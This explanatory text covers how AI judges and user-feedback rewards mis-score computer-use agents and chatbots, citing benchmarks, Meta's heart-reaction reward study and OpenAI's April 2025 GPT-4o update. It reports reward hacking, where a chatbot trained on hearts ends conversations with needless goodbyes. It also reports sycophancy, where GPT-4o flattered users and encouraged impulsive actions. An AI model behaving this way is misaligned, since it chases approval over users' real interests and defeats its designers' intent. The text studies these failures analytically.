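Some of the best measurements of such errors come from studies of computer-use agents, AI systems that operate software by clicking and typing. The judges in most of these studies are also AI models, so their error rates do not carry over directly to people. *CUARewardBench* (2025) contains 272 attempts at desktop tasks and 346 single steps, all labelled by human experts. It tested seven models that judged the attempts from screenshots. The table shows the results for the best one, GLM-4.5V, with two prompts for each kind of verdict.

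| What the model judged | Accuracy | Bad ones it accepted | Good ones it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attempts, lenient prompt | 82% | 29% | 7% |
| Whole attempts, strict prompt | 80% | 17% | 23% |
| Steps, shown only what came before | 68% | 56% | 11% |
| Steps, shown the whole attempt | 67% | 32% | 34% |

About one in five verdicts on whole attempts was wrong, compared with about one in three on steps. Correct step labels would make credit assignment easier, but these were less reliable than the verdicts they were meant to explain. The comparison somewhat understates the reliability of step labels, because the annotators deliberately chose bad steps that looked reasonable and good steps that were not obvious. Without access to what happened later, the model accepted more than half of the bad steps.

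The researchers looked for the cause of 53 of the wrong verdicts on whole attempts. Only one was due to something the screenshots could not show. The agent had compressed an image to under 600 kilobytes, but the file size never appeared on screen. In 16 cases the model misread an image, in nine it misinterpreted an action, and in eight it lacked knowledge of the software. In the other 19, it had the facts right but reasoned badly from them.

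Newer work suggests that looking beyond the screen helps more than this count implies. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a judge that can inspect files, databases and settings after the attempt, as well as the screen. It looks for evidence on each requirement and abstains if it can't tell whether the requirement was met. They compared it with a judge that used the same model but looked only once at the observations it was given. The accuracy figures below count an abstention as a rejection.

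| Test | Accuracy, single look | Accuracy, *VeriCUA* | Failures accepted, single look | Failures accepted, *VeriCUA* | Attempts *VeriCUA* decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone tasks | 78.4% | 90.5% | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| Desktop tasks | 73.4% | 79.5% | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| Scientific software | 71.6% | 86.4% | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

On the phone tasks, Sun and colleagues also tested their judge without access to stored files and data. The judge then reached a verdict on fewer attempts and recognised fewer successes, but it did not accept more failures as successes. The access therefore mostly helped the judge decide cases it would otherwise have left open.

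A judge with only a recording cannot use this remedy, because it requires access to the machine. *OSReward* (2026) is a set of human-labelled recordings from web, mobile and desktop tasks. On its hard cases, the single-look judge was right 57 percent of the time and *VeriCUA* 70 percent. A stronger model raised *VeriCUA*'s accuracy only to 73 percent.

Programs that check the final state of the computer tend to make the opposite mistake, rejecting attempts that succeeded. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), people checked every attempt that such programs had accepted on a desktop benchmark and found no errors. But among the rejected attempts, one annotator found 37 that had succeeded and another found 35, and they agreed on 34. In one case, the agent had added a spreadsheet column in position D, and the program checked only column C.

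### What people miss

People overlook things too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had at least two people judge each of 106 attempts at web tasks. In 22 cases they disagreed about whether the task had succeeded, and in 29 about whether the agent had worked properly. After reading an AI judge's verdict and reasons, they changed 34 of their verdicts on success, or about one in six, 31 of them from success to failure.

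One of them admitted giving too much credit to work that looked mostly right. In one task, the agent found the list of maps the user wanted but never passed it on. In another, it had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions. It set the right filters but picked a car that was not the cheapest. This judge described going back to the screenshots to check, though others may simply have deferred to the AI. The result suggests that approval labels tend to be too lenient when an attempt looks competent, and that a second judge's reasons can be more useful than a second vote.

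### Asking several judges

*CUARewardBench* also tested a panel of three judges, made up of GLM-4.5V with two prompts and a second model. A verdict counted only if all three agreed. We calculate from the reported figures that they agreed on about 65 percent of whole attempts and were wrong on about 8 percent of those. For individual steps, they agreed on only about 45 percent and were wrong on about 17 percent of those.

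This is a clear improvement over a single judge, but a much smaller one than independent judges would give. If the three judges had the same individual error rates but made unrelated mistakes, they would have agreed on about half of the whole attempts and been wrong on fewer than 2 percent of those. The judges therefore share many of their mistakes, which is unsurprising when two of the three are the same model. Judges with different kinds of evidence should do better. In the phone tasks, Sun and colleagues gained more from adding an image-based check than from repeating the same kind of check.

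Leaving out disputed attempts may also remove the ones a reward model most needs. An attempt that breaks one subtle rule is more likely to divide the judges than an obvious failure is. *CUARewardBench* raises a similar concern about losing valuable examples but does not train an agent on the panel's verdicts.

### Hearts for a chatbot

Even a judge who sees and remembers everything can't report effects that haven't happened yet. People often react to a chatbot's reply within seconds, before they have acted on its advice. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used such reactions from Meta's AI chatbot. Users could press and hold a reply to give it a heart, called a "Love" reaction, and about one reply in a thousand received one.

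They chose hearts partly because hearts were associated with longer use. Users whose share of hearted replies was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. For a thumbs-up, the figure was 5 percent. These correlations do not show that the hearted replies caused people to stay.

The reward model learned from a million replies, a tenth of which had hearts. It took up to ten turns of the conversation as input and was trained with cross-entropy loss, as in the logistic label model, to estimate the chance of a heart. A reply without a heart counted as a no, although the user may have liked it without pressing anything. To check the model, Han and colleagues used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts when these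 versions went live.

Nobody had directly trained those ten versions to earn hearts. The researchers next trained three new versions on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, changing only the weight on hearts. They tested each new version live on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
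| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase is about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 percent. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason and answered one user's gibberish with a series of goodbyes. This is *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

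People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. A heart on a farewell may be meant for the whole conversation, but the reward model credited it to the farewell. The model could read the earlier turns, so lack of memory was probably not the reason. It also correctly predicted that hearts would increase. But a heart measures only part of what people want from a chatbot, so even a model that predicts hearts accurately measures only that part.

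### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. For example, suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.8 and 1. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.1, the honest reply wins by 1.0 to 0.9. If the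 weight is 0.3, the flattering reply wins by 1.1 to 1.0, even though the honest reply still scores 0.2 higher on the main signal.

Tests before the release did not reveal the problem. In the live trials, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the trials relied partly on the same quick reactions as the new reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback.

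This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. There is no published comparison of the model with and without the thumbs signal, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The thumbs signal probably contributed, but we can't tell how much.

### Asking again later

One remedy is to ask for the verdict after the effects have appeared. Someone who quit a job on a flattering chatbot's advice might approve of the chatbot that day and disapprove a month later. But by then the person may have read hundreds of other replies, so if the late verdict covers the chatbot as a whole, it is much harder to tell which replies led to it. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to model.

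Asking about one particular reply avoids some of this difficulty, but memory fades. After several weeks, people judge an event less by its details and more by what they know about such events in general. A late label may therefore be less influenced by the peak and the ending, but also less informative about what happened.

A few late labels could still help check the quick ones. If the replies with the most hearts get worse verdicts a month later, the designers know to give hearts less weight. OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, and Han and colleagues name retention and trust as signals to explore, but neither reports a test of this.

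### Demonstrations as an anchor

Starting from demonstrations was not enough to keep either chat system from chasing quick approval, even though the person who writes a model reply can take time to consider its consequences. OpenAI first trains its models on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. Han and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and they added a penalty for moving away from it.

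The penalty, known as a KL penalty, measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old model's on average. It does little to stop a rare bad habit from becoming more common, and is better at preventing large changes across all replies. A fourfold increase in "bye", from 0.7 to 2.8 percent of replies, by itself adds about as much to the penalty as shifting an even choice between two replies to 59 to 41.

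Neither company reports training a version without demonstrations, so the demonstrations may have prevented a worse result. They shaped the policy but not the reward for quick approval. A joint estimate would also use them as evidence about the reward. If hundreds of demonstrated replies to a confusing message ask what the user meant, and none says goodbye, those demonstrations would be very improbable under a reward that favours goodbyes.

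No study here has tested this on a chatbot, and the photograph of the table shows how it could fail. If the learner treats a million quick reactions as independent evidence, their shared bias can outweigh a few thousand demonstrations. Han and colleagues suggest optimising for hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, an anchor that does not depend on this balance. They expect this to allow a goodbye at the real end of a conversation but not in the middle, though they have not tried it.
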